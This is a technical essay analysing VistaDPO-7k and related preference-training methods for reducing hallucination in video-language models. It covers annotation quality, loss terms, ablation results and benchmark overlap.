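The records do not indicate whether a box marks an object's appearance, its disappearance or a frame needed for the question. In a record about a baby and a red toy, the toy has nine boxes between 10.58 and 46.61 seconds, with none between 24.26 and 44.64. The toy may have been out of sight for those 20 seconds, or it may have stayed in view without anything happening that required a new keyframe.

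The toy and the baby have no box times in common, though some are close, such as 16.18 seconds for the toy and 16.35 for the baby. A program that needs their relative position has to combine boxes from different frames, which is fine for a gap of 0.17 seconds unless something moves fast. In the juice record, the person and the juice both have boxes at 13.11 seconds, and the juice's box lies entirely inside the person's. That would fit someone holding or pouring the juice, so the annotators may have added this frame for the question.

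The printed records also contain fewer objects than the rule suggests. The bottle record has boxes for the bottle but none for the lady, although the question is about her and a viewer would have to look at her mouth to see her take a sip.

The coordinates have up to four decimals but are probably less precise than that suggests. Every horizontal value is a whole multiple of 3.2 in the river record and of about 1.2 in the bottle record. This pattern would arise if annotators drew on a frame that their tool had shrunk to fit a window, and the tool then scaled the boxes back up. Moving the mouse by one pixel would then shift an edge in the river record by 3.2 pixels. One of the tree's boxes runs from 9.6 to 1,942.4 pixels, about 22 pixels past the edge of the frame, which appears from the other boxes to be 1,920 pixels wide. Software can easily cut off the excess, but quality control missed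 the error.

### From keyframes to events

Part of the training compares a clip in which the relevant event happens with one in which it does not, which requires knowing when the event starts and ends. The printed records have no fields for these times, and Huang and colleagues give no rule for deriving them. The illustration of the procedure includes only the times when objects appear and disappear.

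The obvious rule would be to take everything between the first and last boxes. For the bottle, this gives 12.34 to 15.78 seconds, a plausible length for a sip. For the juice, it gives 0.57 to 20.05 seconds, which is probably much longer than the pouring took. For the river, it gives 0.08 to 171.12 seconds, but that question is about a fixed position, so there is no event to find. Another rule would be to take two seconds on either side of a frame that matters for the question. Around 13.11 seconds in the juice record, this would give a clip of 4 seconds instead of 19.5.

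The choice of rule could affect the results. If nobody pours anything in most of the supposedly relevant clip, it differs less from the irrelevant clip, and the model can learn less from comparing them. Anyone repeating the experiment has to choose a rule without guidance from the paper, unless the code specifies one. The paper's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, refers readers to a GitHub repository for the code and data. The page lists no linked dataset, though one may exist without a link. The paper does not name a licence for the data, and users would presumably also have to follow the terms of the 14 source datasets.

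### Two annotators per video

The annotators were all PhD students who had the same training and used the same tool. Two of them independently marked each of the 3,878 videos. Huang and colleagues compared the two sets of marks and discarded samples with discrepancies.

They do not define a discrepancy, and some tolerance must have applied, because two people almost never draw exactly the same box. The usual measure is IoU, short for intersection over union, which divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover. The first box in the bottle record is 105.7 pixels wide and 87.6 high. If the second annotator had drawn a box of the same size 10 pixels further right and 10 pixels lower, the IoU would be

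$$\frac{95.7 \times 77.6}{2 \times 105.7 \times 87.6 - 95.7 \times 77.6} \approx 0.67$$

A threshold of 0.5 would keep this sample, but 0.7 would discard it. The annotators can also disagree about which frames the question requires, and about which frames to mark, since the 30% rule leaves some room for judgement.

Discarding samples on which annotators disagree is a reasonable way to remove careless mistakes, such as a box around the wrong cup. But it also removes samples where they disagree because the video is difficult, for instance when an object is blurred or half hidden, or when an action has no clear beginning. A model trained on the rest gets less practice with the footage that people find hard to read. A third annotator could have settled some of these cases, at additional cost.

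How much this matters depends on the discard rate, and Huang and colleagues report neither that rate nor an agreement score. If they started with 7,500 candidates, they discarded 4%, and the effect is probably small. If they started with 14,400, half the candidates were too ambiguous for two trained people to mark the same way. The counts in the table don't help us estimate the rate. All ten are multiples of 100, so there may have been a quota for each type. If so, annotators would have replaced discarded samples with ones that were easier to agree on, and the final counts would be the same whatever the discard rate.

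The paper also does not make clear how far the double check covered GPT-4's sentences. It describes a check on the annotation of each video, but no separate step in which people compared the rewritten answers with the footage.

### Wrong answers that no model gave

For RLHF-V, people corrected the false parts of a model's real responses. For VistaDPO-7k, GPT-4 wrote the chosen answer to be right and the rejected ones to be wrong, so nobody had to compare them. Annotators marked where the evidence is in the video, but the dataset doesn't record what a person found objectionable in a video-language model's real output.

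With this method, the correct answer is known from the start, so the verdict should seldom be wrong. But the model may be unlikely to make the errors it is trained to avoid. Suppose a model would give the umbrella answer once in a million attempts, and training lowers this to once in a billion. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no change in the chosen answer, the bracket in the DPO loss becomes $0.1 \times \log 1000 \approx 0.69$, and the loss drops from 0.693 to about 0.406, yet hardly anyone would notice a difference in the model's answers. The relevant wrong answers should be less prone to this problem, since a model could well mistake a bag for the source of the liquid. Huang and colleagues do not report how likely their trained models were to give either kind of wrong answer.

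The chosen answers can be just as far from what a model would write itself. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang et al., 2025), the paper behind Microsoft Research's *OPA-DPO* method, warns that a model may fail to learn from expert corrections that differ too much from its own answers. OPA-DPO therefore adjusts the model slightly before preference training to make it more likely to produce the corrected answers. With 4,800 samples, the paper reports a hallucination rate on the AMBER benchmark 13.26% lower than the previous best method, which used 16,000. This gives some support to the warning, but the model tested describes images, and short answers about video may differ less from what a model would write.

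Separately written answers can also differ in style, and a model could learn to tell them apart by style alone. *VaPR* (2025), a method for making preference pairs about images, addresses this by having the language model GPT-4o edit the correct answer as little as possible, so that the rejected version is wrong but similar in style and length. In the bottle, juice and river records, length is a weak clue, since the chosen answers have 12, 10 and 17 words and the rejected ones have 11 to 21. Wording may be a clue in the bottle record, where the chosen answer opens by repeating the question ("After opening the bottle") and neither rejected answer does. A model could learn to prefer answers that repeat the question without looking at the video. The juice record is less vulnerable to this because all three of its answers begin with "The person" and end with "during the video". Three records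 are too few to tell which pattern is typical.

The pairs are useful despite these weaknesses. When Huang and colleagues trained the model Video-LLaVA on them with ordinary DPO, its overall score on VideoHallucer, a test of video hallucination, rose from 17.8 to 38.1. Ordinary DPO does not use the times or boxes, so this gain came only from the text of the answers.

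## Training a video-language model to depend on the marked evidence

The times and boxes in VistaDPO-7k can only help if training varies the model's visual input. If the lady's sip is visible between 12.34 and 15.78 seconds, the model should assign a lower probability to the answer that she takes a sip when it is given another part of the video, or when the bottle is covered. A visual contrast pair makes this comparison by keeping the question and answer the same and pairing an intact visual input with a damaged or irrelevant one.

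### From highlighted passages to cropped images

The idea comes from older work on classifiers. In 2007, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko asked annotators who labelled film reviews as positive or negative to highlight the passages that justified the label, which they called annotator rationales. They made copies of each review with a highlighted passage removed, and trained the classifier to be less certain of the label on the copy than on the original. Donahue and Grauman applied the method to images in 2011, with annotators outlining the region that justified a label.

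A linear model shows what such a copy adds. Suppose the score of an answer is

$$s(v) = a + \sum_k w_k v_k$$

where $v_k$ is the content of region $k$ of the visual input, $w_k$ is the influence of that region on the score, and $a$ is how plausible the answer sounds without looking. For an intact input $v$ and a damaged input $v'$, the difference is

$$s(v) - s(v') = \sum_k w_k (v_k - v'_k)$$

The term $a$ cancels, so training can't widen the gap by making the answer more plausible in general. If the damage covers only region 3, every difference except $v_3 - v'_3$ is zero, and training changes only $w_3$. With an unrelated image in place of the damaged one, all the regions differ and training can change any of the weights. A video-language model isn't linear and uses the same parameters for all regions, so training separates the regions less cleanly in practice, but this is the basic reason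 to expect a box to help.

*MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) brought this kind of comparison into DPO for models that answer questions about images. The researchers had noticed that the images made little difference to ordinary DPO. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without any. The version trained without images did about as well on MMHal-Bench, or slightly better.

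Their remedy is an additional loss. Write $x$ for the question alone, $v_w$ for the original image and $v_l$ for the damaged one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v_w, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid v_w, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v_l, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid v_l, x)}\right)$$

This is the DPO loss, but it compares the chosen answer given the original image with the same answer given a damaged one. The damaged image is a random crop of the original, so nobody has to mark anything. Wang and colleagues describe it as cropping less than 20% of the image, which could mean keeping or removing that share. They probably keep it, because they say the result contains too little visual information.

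A second addition, the anchor, pushes the reward of the chosen answer above zero to stop its probability from falling. The ablation on Bunny separates the two. The first column of figures is the share of responses on Object HalBench that mention an absent object, and the second is the score on MMHal-Bench, out of 6:

| Training | Invented object (%) | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 2.11 |
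| Ordinary DPO | 44.3 | 2.28 |
| DPO and anchor | 40.3 | 2.36 |
| DPO and image term | 34.3 | 2.50 |
| DPO, anchor and image term | 27.0 | 2.96 |

The image term helps more than the anchor, and using both helps most. On MMHal-Bench, scores improved most on questions with a false premise about the image, rising from 1.50 with ordinary DPO to 4.17 with the full method. But part of the drop in hallucination may come from more cautious descriptions. On AMBER, the share of the objects in an image that Bunny mentioned fell from 74.1% with ordinary DPO to 67.4%.

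The type of damage to the image also affected the results. When Wang and colleagues used an unrelated image instead of a small crop, 40.7% of responses contained an invented object, no better than without the image term. The unrelated image did help on MMHal-Bench, where the score was 2.81. They suggest that an unrelated image is too easy to recognise as wrong, while a crop shares some content with the original, so the model has to look more closely.

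### The five loss terms of VistaDPO

Huang and colleagues extended this approach to video and used human marks to decide what to damage. Their method, VistaDPO, adds up five losses:

| Term | What it compares | Marks it needs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | The chosen answer and two rejected ones, given the same video | None | 1 |
| Video | The video and an unrelated one from the same training batch | None | 1 |
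| Clip | A segment with the event and a segment without it | Timestamps | 0.4 |
| Object | A keyframe and the same keyframe with the object covered | Keyframe and box | 0.2 |
| Token | How far the model has drifted from the reference model on the chosen and the rejected answer | Keyframe | 0.1 |

The response term is ordinary DPO, except that it uses a weighted sum of the two rejected answers instead of a single rejected answer. The video, clip and object terms use visual contrast pairs.

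For the bottle record, the clip term could compare the segment from 12.34 to 15.78 seconds with an earlier one in which the bottle is still closed. Suppose the reference model gives the sip answer a log-probability of −20 with the first segment and −21 with the second. If training changes these to −18 and −23, the bracket in the loss is $0.1 \times (2 - (-2)) = 0.4$, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.513. The clip term has a weight of 0.4, so its contribution to the total falls from 0.277 to 0.205.

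For the object term, a program could take the keyframe at 14.56 seconds and cover the rectangle around the bottle, about 76 pixels wide and 89 high. Suppose that before training, the log-probability of the sip answer is −22 with either frame, and that after training, it is −21 with the intact frame and −23.5 with the covered one. After training, the bracket is 0.25, the loss is 0.576, and the weighted contribution has fallen from 0.139 to 0.115. But the record has no box for the lady. If the frame shows her with a hand raised to her mouth, a viewer could still guess the right answer from the covered frame, and training would lower the probability of a sensible guess.

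Most of the weight is on the terms that need no marks. At the start of training, the log-probability of the chosen answer has a coefficient of 0.05 in the response term, 0.05 in the video term, 0.02 in the clip term and 0.01 in the object term. The clip and object terms, which use timestamps and boxes, therefore contribute 0.03 of the total of 0.13 on the intact inputs, or 23%. Huang and colleagues also tried different weights on EventHallusion, one of the benchmarks in their main results. If they chose the final weights this way, the EventHallusion scores are somewhat inflated.

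As with ordinary DPO, these terms can improve while the chosen answer loses probability. Yuan and colleagues identified conditions for this that are plausible here. The two gradients should overlap strongly because both are for the same answer, and the gradient for the probability being lowered should be larger because the model is less sure of the answer without the evidence. The anchor in Wang and colleagues' method guards against this, but VistaDPO has no anchor, and its response term raises the probability of the chosen answer only relative to the rejected ones.

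### What the token term trains

The token term has a different form from the others. At each position in an answer, one can measure how far the trained model's probabilities for the next token differ from those of the reference model. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. Write $D(y)$ for the sum of these divergences over all the positions of answer $y$, given the keyframe. The loss is then

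$$\mathcal{L}_t = \text{sg}\big(\beta D(y_w)\big) - \beta D(y_l)$$

where sg, the stop-gradient operator, means that training treats what is inside as a constant. The first part therefore has no effect on the model. The second part lowers the loss whenever the model moves away from the reference model on the rejected answer, and it sets no limit to this.

The token term does not show whether training raised or lowered a word's probability. Suppose that at one position of the glass answer the reference model gives "glass" a probability of 0.5 and another word the other 0.5. The divergence is about 0.51 whether training lowers "glass" to 0.1 or raises it to 0.9. The token term alone therefore does not discourage the false word, and the response term has to supply the direction. The name is also a little misleading, because the term does not use marks on individual words and counts "she" in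 the same way as "glass".

A longer formula in the paper's appendix puts the stop-gradient operator on the rejected answer instead. That version would train the model differently, by holding it close to the reference model on the chosen answer. The two formulas cannot both describe the term that produced the results.

### A rejected answer in the visual terms

There is a similar problem in the formula for the video term, which Huang and colleagues print as

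$$u_v = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v_w, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid v_w, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid v_l, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid v_l, x)}$$

The rejected answer $y_l$ in the second fraction is probably a misprint for the chosen answer $y_w$. The text introduces $u_v$ as a function of only the two videos, the question and the chosen answer. A figure caption also describes $v_w$ as more likely than $v_l$ to produce the chosen answer, which fits a comparison with the same answer on both sides. The clip and object terms follow the same formula, so the possible misprint affects all three visual terms.

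A rejected answer in the second fraction would let the model lower its loss without using the video. Suppose a model ignores the video and, as in the earlier example, training raises the log-probability of the sip answer by 2 and lowers that of the glass answer by 3. With the printed formula, the bracket is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$ and the loss falls to 0.474. With the sip answer in both fractions, the bracket is $0.1 \times (2 - 2) = 0$ and the loss stays at 0.693, so the model has to use the video to lower it.

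The released code should show which version Huang and colleagues trained with, and it is worth checking before repeating the method. If the code follows the printed formula, some of the improvement they attribute to visual comparison may come from extra training on the text.

### An offset that does not cancel

*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) raises an objection that applies even with the chosen answer on both sides. In ordinary DPO, the term $\log Z$ cancels because both answers have the same input. In a visual contrast pair the inputs differ, so the difference in reward is

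$$r(v_w,x,y_w) - r(v_l,x,y_w) = u + \beta \log Z(v_w,x) - \beta \log Z(v_l,x)$$

where $u$ is the bracket that the loss uses. The loss leaves out the last two terms, and their difference varies from one training example to the next. If it is −0.5 and $u$ is 0.4, the actual difference in reward is −0.1, and the loss treats a wrongly ranked pair as a correctly ranked one. The paper argues that this limits how well such training can work.

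Although the loss does not follow from DPO's derivation, lowering it still raises the answer's probability given the intact input relative to its probability given the damaged input. The results with Bunny suggest that this reduces hallucination in practice.

*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* also describes a symmetrical form for when the second input has its own correct answer. If another clip showed the lady pouring the drink into a glass, a second loss could make the glass answer more likely with that clip than with the original. The two losses have equal and opposite offsets, which would cancel if both comparisons were in a single logistic function but don't cancel in separate losses. VistaDPO's damaged inputs have no correct answer, so the model learns that the sip answer should be less likely when the bottle is covered, but not what to answer instead.

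### What each term adds on VideoHallucer

VideoHallucer pairs a basic question about a video with a question that contains a hallucinated detail. The overall score counts a pair only if the model answers both questions correctly. Before training, Video-LLaVA answered 95.1% of the basic questions correctly but only 20.3% of the hallucinated ones, which is what one would expect from a model that agrees with nearly everything. Huang and colleagues trained it with different combinations of terms:

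| Training | Basic | Hallucinated | Overall | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 20.3 | 17.8 | |
| Ordinary DPO on VistaDPO-7k | 95.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 | 20.3 |
| Response term | 95.8 | 52.3 | 39.8 | 1.7 |
| Response and video terms | 97.2 | 60.1 | 46.6 | 6.8 |
| Response, video and clip terms | 97.6 | 61.5 | 49.4 | 2.8 |
| All five terms | 98.2 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 4.9 |

Accuracy on basic questions rises along with accuracy on hallucinated ones, so the model has not just learned to disagree. By contrast, Hound-DPO, an earlier method that applies ordinary DPO to video with its own dataset, raised the overall score to 29.5 but lowered accuracy on basic questions to 83.4%.

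Most of the improvement does not depend on the marks. The overall score rises by 36.5 points, of which 28.8 come from ordinary DPO, the second rejected answer and the comparison with an unrelated video. The clip, object and token terms add the other 7.7 points, about a fifth of the gain.

Timestamps and boxes do not account for all of this fifth. Removing only the clip term lowers the full method's score by 1.3 points, removing only the object term lowers it by 1.5, and removing the object and token terms together lowers it by 4.9. The token term, which uses neither a box nor a visual contrast pair, thus seems to add 3.4 points when the object term is absent. Huang and colleagues did not include a run that removes only the token term, so its effect alongside the object term is unknown.

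The clip term adds 2.8 points without the object and token terms, but only 1.3 with them. This suggests that the model learns partly the same thing from these terms. It also means that the gains in the last column depend on the order in which the terms are added.

Differences of 1.3 and 1.5 points are small enough to need caution. On a test with 1,000 question pairs, a score of 54% has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of questions alone. The error is usually smaller when two models are compared on the same questions, but scores also vary slightly with the random seed used in training, and the ablation has only one run per setting. The marks probably help a little on this benchmark, but the results do not establish how much each kind of mark contributes.

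Huang and colleagues measured more directly whether the model depends on the evidence, by comparing the log-likelihood it assigns with the original input and with a masked one. The average difference was 1.86 for Video-LLaVA, 1.26 after Hound-DPO and 3.85 after VistaDPO. For VistaDPO without the object term it was 2.42, so that term accounts for 1.43 of the 1.99 increase over Video-LLaVA. The object term appears to make the model more sensitive to masking, which is close to what it was trained for. But it adds only 1.5 points of accuracy on VideoHallucer, so most of the added sensitivity doesn't lead to correct answers there.

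In one example, the models were asked whether a girl plays with her pet. The original video showed them together, and all the models answered correctly. Huang and colleagues then masked frames so that the girl and the pet never appeared at the same time, and only the model trained with VistaDPO recognised that there was no interaction. This is the desired behaviour, but it is a single example.

### Relative gains and points

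In their introduction, Huang and colleagues report average improvements of 53.92% for Video-LLaVA and 26.42% for PLLaVA, the second model they trained. Both figures equal the plain average of 19 relative changes, one for each column in the main result tables. This average gives a lot of weight to scores that start low. For Video-LLaVA, the median improvement is 30%, and two VideoHallucer columns, which rise by 217% and 205%, account for 41% of the sum. For PLLaVA, the median is 14%, and one of the largest improvements, 100%, is a rise from 3.1 to 6.2 points on one group of EventHallusion descriptions.

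On EventHallusion, Video-LLaVA also gained more points on yes-or-no questions than on free descriptions. Its overall score on yes-or-no questions rose from 45.9 to 67.2, and its score on questions designed to mislead the model rose from 41.2 to 95.1. Its overall score on descriptions rose from 7.6 to 12.1, so by this measure the trained model's descriptions were still mostly wrong.

The gains are smaller on MVBench, which has 4,000 questions in 20 tasks on understanding what happens over time. PLLaVA's average rose from 46.6 to 49.3, a relative gain of about 6%, and Video-LLaVA's rose from 43.0 to 46.3, about 8%. The average of 19 changes excludes these two gains.

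The results on individual tasks partly fit the annotations. On action localization, where the model has to work out when something happens, PLLaVA gained 9.5 points and Video-LLaVA 6.0. On action sequence, both gained only 1.5 points, or about three questions if the tasks are equally large, perhaps because the training data has few records on sequences. On object shuffle, where the model has to follow a hidden object, Video-LLaVA fell from 41.0 to 39.5. There is no ablation on MVBench, so the gain in action localization could come from the clip term, the text of the answers or both.

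### Ways of damaging the input

Huang and colleagues also compared several ways of making the damaged input. For the whole video, they tried an unrelated video, a black one, a reversed one and one with half its frames masked. For the clip, they also tried a segment of the same video in which the event does not occur. For the object, they tried covering it or moving it elsewhere in the frame.

The VistaDPO paper concludes that reversal works best for the whole video, an irrelevant segment for the clip and a moved object for the keyframe. But the scores in its text are inconsistent. The standard version of VistaDPO uses an unrelated video, an irrelevant segment and a covered object. These three settings describe the same model, so they should have the same score on any one test, but the text gives 54.3 for the unrelated video, 64.8 for the irrelevant segment and 64.3 for the covered object.

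A likely explanation is that the text mixes scores from two benchmarks, since the figure it discusses covers both VideoHallucer and EventHallusion. The standard model's overall score is 54.3 on VideoHallucer and 67.2 on the yes-or-no questions of EventHallusion, and 67.2 is also the score the text gives for reversal. The ranking is therefore unreliable, because the apparent advantage of reversal over an unrelated video, 67.2 against 54.3, may just be the difference between the two tests.

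There are also reasons to doubt that one kind of damage would be best for all questions:

| Damage | Where it should help | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed video | Order and direction of movement | Colours, numbers and written text are the same in reverse |
| Irrelevant segment | Actions and events | The answer may be visible throughout the video |
| Covered object | Identity and attributes of an object | The surroundings may still give the answer away |
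| Moved object | Spatial relations | The object is still there, so many answers remain correct |

For example, a car that is red in the original video is still red when the video is reversed, so a loss that lowers the probability of "red" for the reversed video penalises a correct answer. Reversal would often have this problem in VistaDPO-7k, where more than half of the records are about perception, not time. One could choose how to damage the video based on the type of question, which the dataset's ten categories would make fairly easy.

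Huang and colleagues also used reversal as a test. They reversed all the videos in the temporal part of VideoHallucer and changed the correct answers to match. Video-LLaVA and Hound-DPO lost a lot of accuracy, while the model trained with VistaDPO lost much less. Since the standard method does not train on reversed videos, this is some evidence that the model learned about order more generally, although the comparison does not isolate the effect of the clip term.

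### Does the location of the marks matter?

The ablation compares training with and without the object term. It does not compare a box around the right object with a box somewhere else, so the improvement could come from the location of the box or from showing the model damaged frames of any kind. A model might even learn to lower the probability of an answer whenever it sees an artificial rectangle, which would reduce the object loss without teaching it anything about bottles.

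A control with randomly placed marks would separate these explanations. It would move the box in each keyframe to a random place that doesn't overlap the object, without resizing it, and train as before. For the clip term, it would replace the relevant segment with a random one of equal length. If the improvement disappears, the location matters, but if it stays, hand-drawn boxes are unnecessary for this purpose. Huang and colleagues report no such control, which would be especially informative because Wang and colleagues obtained their large improvement on images from random crops. For video, the closest equivalent in the ablation is the unrelated video, which needs no marks and contributes more than the clip and object terms appear to.

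Another difficulty is that three of the four benchmarks for general video questions draw on collections whose validation sets supplied videos to VistaDPO-7k. Huang and colleagues describe these tests as zero-shot, which normally means that the model has had no training on the benchmark. Even if separate test sets kept the test videos out of training, the model was trained on the same kinds of clips and questions.

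Video-LLaVA improved by 25.7 points on the fourth benchmark, TGIF-QA, more than on any of the other three. TGIF-QA is not among the 14 sources, so familiar material cannot explain the whole improvement. MVBench needs a similar check because its 11 source datasets include STAR and CLEVRER, which also supply videos to VistaDPO-7k. VistaDPO-7k also draws on other benchmarks, such as Video-MME and TempCompass, and the shared videos should be removed from these before they are used to test a model trained on VistaDPO-7k.

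Finally, the experiments cover only two models, Video-LLaVA from 2023 and PLLaVA from 2024, both with 7 billion parameters. The ablation covers only Video-LLaVA, whose initial score of 17.8 left a lot of room for improvement. PLLaVA rose from 38.1 to 57.8 with the full method, but without an ablation it is unclear how much of this gain came from the marks. Newer models may gain less, as Zou and colleagues found for images with Qwen2.5-VL.

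Other groups have tested Wang and colleagues' image method more than VistaDPO, the video method. *LPOI* (2025) trained two sizes of LLaVA-v1.5 and the newer Idefics2-8B on the same 10,000 preference pairs with ordinary DPO, Wang and colleagues' method and its own method. A similar comparison for VistaDPO would need a current video-language model and the same records for every method. *LongVPO* (2026), a later preference method for long videos, cites VistaDPO, but no published study seems to have reused VistaDPO's data or rerun its losses on newer models. The VistaDPO paper's page on Hugging Face also had no linked models as of July 2026, which is weak evidence that few others have built on it.

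## Marked pairs made by programs instead of annotators

For VistaDPO-7k, annotators started from a question and searched the video for the evidence. A program can instead pick a segment first and then have a model write a question about it, so the position of the evidence is known in advance. Programs can also change the times in a correct answer, or compare a model's boxes with boxes that come with a dataset. None of these methods needs new marks by hand, but errors in model-written captions, questions and answers can end up in the training data.

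### Answers from a video with a segment missing

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the reverse order to long videos in *Temporal Preference Optimization for Long-Form Video Understanding*. Their method, TPO, produces localized pairs about one short segment and comprehensive pairs about the whole video.

For a localized pair, a program takes a segment from a long video. CogVLM2, an image model, captions a few of its frames, and the language model GPT-4o-mini writes questions from the captions. The model being trained then answers each question twice, once from the segment alone and once from the rest of the video. The answer from the segment becomes the chosen one. For example, if a board with a sales figure appears only in the segment, the model can read the figure there, but with the rest of the video it has to guess or say that it can't tell.

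For a comprehensive pair, the chosen answer comes from up to 32 frames spread over the whole video, and the rejected answer comes from a version with some segments removed.

GPT-4o-mini then discards pairs in which the chosen answer is wrong or the rejected one is at least as good. It compares the answers with the captions, not the frames. If CogVLM2 mistakes a kettle for a jug, the filter is unlikely to catch the mistake, because the question and the check are both based on it.

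Both answers are paired with the full video in training. The loss is ordinary DPO plus a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer, the usual remedy for likelihood displacement. The segment's start and end times affect only the content of the answers and do not enter the loss, so credit assignment within an answer is no finer than in ordinary DPO.

Li and colleagues made 10,000 pairs for LongVA-7B, a model for long videos, and tested it on three benchmarks that include long videos. The scores are percentages of correct answers, without subtitles for Video-MME:

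| Training | LongVideoBench | MLVU | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 58.8 | 52.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen answers | 52.7 | 58.9 | 53.9 |
| Localized pairs only | 53.5 | 58.7 | 54.0 |
| Comprehensive pairs only | 53.4 | 58.5 | 53.8 |
| Both kinds of pair | 54.2 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

On LongVideoBench and Video-MME, about half the gain comes from fine-tuning on the chosen answers, and the rejected answers add 1.5 and 1.2 points respectively. On MLVU, neither kind of pair helps on its own, but a mixture of the same total size adds 2.9 points. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the two kinds complement each other. They may be right, but each setting was run only once, so I would treat the result as tentative until it is repeated.

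Localized pairs also do barely better than comprehensive ones, even though the program drops segments for comprehensive pairs without checking where the answer is. The two types also use different questions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of which segment is removed. A control would keep the localized questions and remove a random segment of the same length. Without it, there is no evidence that the choice of segment matters.

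A later evaluation found a smaller benefit from TPO for its stronger model, LLaVA-Video-7B. Li and colleagues report that TPO raised the model's Video-MME score from 63.3 to 65.6, but *VideoPASTA* (Kulkarni and Fazli, 2025) reports 62.4 both with and without TPO, and a difference of only 0.1 on LongVideoBench. This evaluation used at most 32 frames per video, which may put TPO at a disadvantage, since LongVA's gains from TPO were expected to appear with longer inputs. TPO did raise the score by 3.6 points on NeXTQA, which has shorter clips.

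The original LongVA model did worse with 128 frames than with 64, while the version trained with TPO kept improving.

### Errors written to order

Kulkarni and Fazli produce wrong answers by telling the model being trained which kind of mistake to make. They took 3,000 videos from ActivityNet and had InternVL2.5-38B, a large vision-language model, write ten questions about each. The model being trained first answers each question properly from densely sampled frames. It then answers three more times from sparse frames, with instructions to make a spatial, temporal or cross-frame error. For example, it may describe a hidden object as fully visible, treat consecutive actions as simultaneous, or call the same car "a new red car" when it appears from another angle.

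This gives 90,000 possible pairs, of which a filter kept 7,020, or 7.8%. The filter is Qwen2.5-32B, a language model that compares the texts. It can detect when two answers contradict each other but can't determine which one matches the video. In a sample of 200 records, GPT-4o found the intended type of error in 92.3% of the rejected answers.

The records contain no times or boxes. Their only mark is the type of error, which indicates in what respect an answer is wrong but not where in the video to look. Kulkarni and Fazli tested the value of these types by training Qwen2.5-VL on one at a time. The scores are for four groups of Video-MME questions:

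| Errors in the rejected answers | Pairs | Temporal | Spatial | Action | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 35.0 | 63.6 | 54.0 | 55.9 |
| Temporal | 2,300 | 44.0 | 67.1 | 49.2 | 51.3 |
| Spatial | 2,300 | 40.1 | 74.8 | 55.0 | 55.4 |
| Cross-frame | 2,300 | 43.3 | 66.8 | 54.9 | 57.2 |
| All three | 7,020 | 45.2 | 78.6 | 56.1 | 58.4 |

Spatial errors help most with spatial questions. Temporal errors have a less specific effect, since cross-frame errors improve the temporal score almost as much and do not reduce the action and object scores. The mixture scores highest in every column, but it also has three times as many pairs, so the table does not show how much of the improvement comes from variety and how much from the extra pairs.

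Another ablation suggests that withholding frames matters more than the instruction to make a mistake. Qwen2.5-VL gained an average of 0.2 points over seven benchmarks when the good and bad answers both came from dense frames, and 1.0 points when the bad answers came from sparse frames. The ratio of dense to sparse frames was 32 to 1, although the paper describes these numbers as frames per second in one place and limits the input to 32 frames per video in another.

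### Keeping the answer and altering the clip

*PaMi-VDPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses no wrong answers. It starts from about 10,000 ordinary question-answer records, and a program alters the clip during training. The loss is a visual contrast term like the one Wang and colleagues used for images. VistaDPO hides marked objects for the same purpose, but PaMi-VDPO's records have no marks, so the program may alter something irrelevant to the answer.

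One record contains a question about where a metal container is placed. A reversed clip shows the location just as well as the original, so training penalises a correct answer, as with the red car in the reversed video. Ding and colleagues call this a false rejection.

Their solution is to make two altered clips for each record. One is usually another clip from the same long video, and the other has its frames in shuffled order. The method gives more weight to the clip that changes the model's output more. If $d_i$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, between the outputs for the original and for altered clip $i$, the weights are

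$$a_i = \frac{e^{d_i}}{\sum_j e^{d_j}}$$

The weighted sum of the two rewards replaces the rejected reward in the loss. In the paper's illustration, the reversed container clip gets a weight of 0.2 and a clip from elsewhere in the video gets 0.8. The formula can't produce weights this far apart from a single pair of probability distributions, because their divergence is at most 1, even with base-2 logarithms, which limits the larger weight to $e/(e+1) \approx 0.73$. Unless the code sums divergences over many tokens, a false rejection keeps at least 27% of the weight.

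Ding and colleagues compared several methods on the model LLaVA-OneVision with the same source records. For ordinary DPO, they generated answers from altered videos and had GPT-4o label them. The first three columns are VideoHallucer scores, and the last is an average over three general benchmarks:

| Training | Basic | Hallucinated | Overall | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 60.8 | 48.5 | 67.0 |
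| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 61.1 | 50.1 | 68.0 |
| Ordinary DPO | 81.9 | 66.2 | 51.2 | 67.6 |
| One altered clip | 75.5 | 67.9 | 51.1 | 65.9 |
| Two weighted clips | 82.8 | 69.9 | 53.8 | 68.2 |

Training with one altered clip raises accuracy on hallucinated questions by 7.1 points but lowers accuracy on basic questions by 8.6. The model becomes more inclined to disagree, as one would expect when training sometimes penalises true answers. Using two weighted clips avoids most of the drop on basic questions.

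The weights account for only part of the improvement. With equal weights, the hallucination score still rises by 4.6 points, compared with 5.3 for the full method. The weights matter more for the general benchmarks, where the gain is 1.2 points with the full method and 0.4 with equal weights. Using the model's own reactions to find the relevant change is also somewhat circular. A model that ignores the video most needs the method's guidance, but it reacts little to any alteration, so its weights will be nearly equal and provide little guidance.

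### Changing a stated time span

Zeng and colleagues object to making rejected answers from degraded video because it is unclear which part of the answer is wrong, or whether any part is. They instead start from a correct answer and change a known part of it. They take the correct answers from E.T. Instruct 164K, a dataset whose answers already include times. One record is for a video on preparing a mango, with steps at 75–83, 120–128 and 126–128 seconds.

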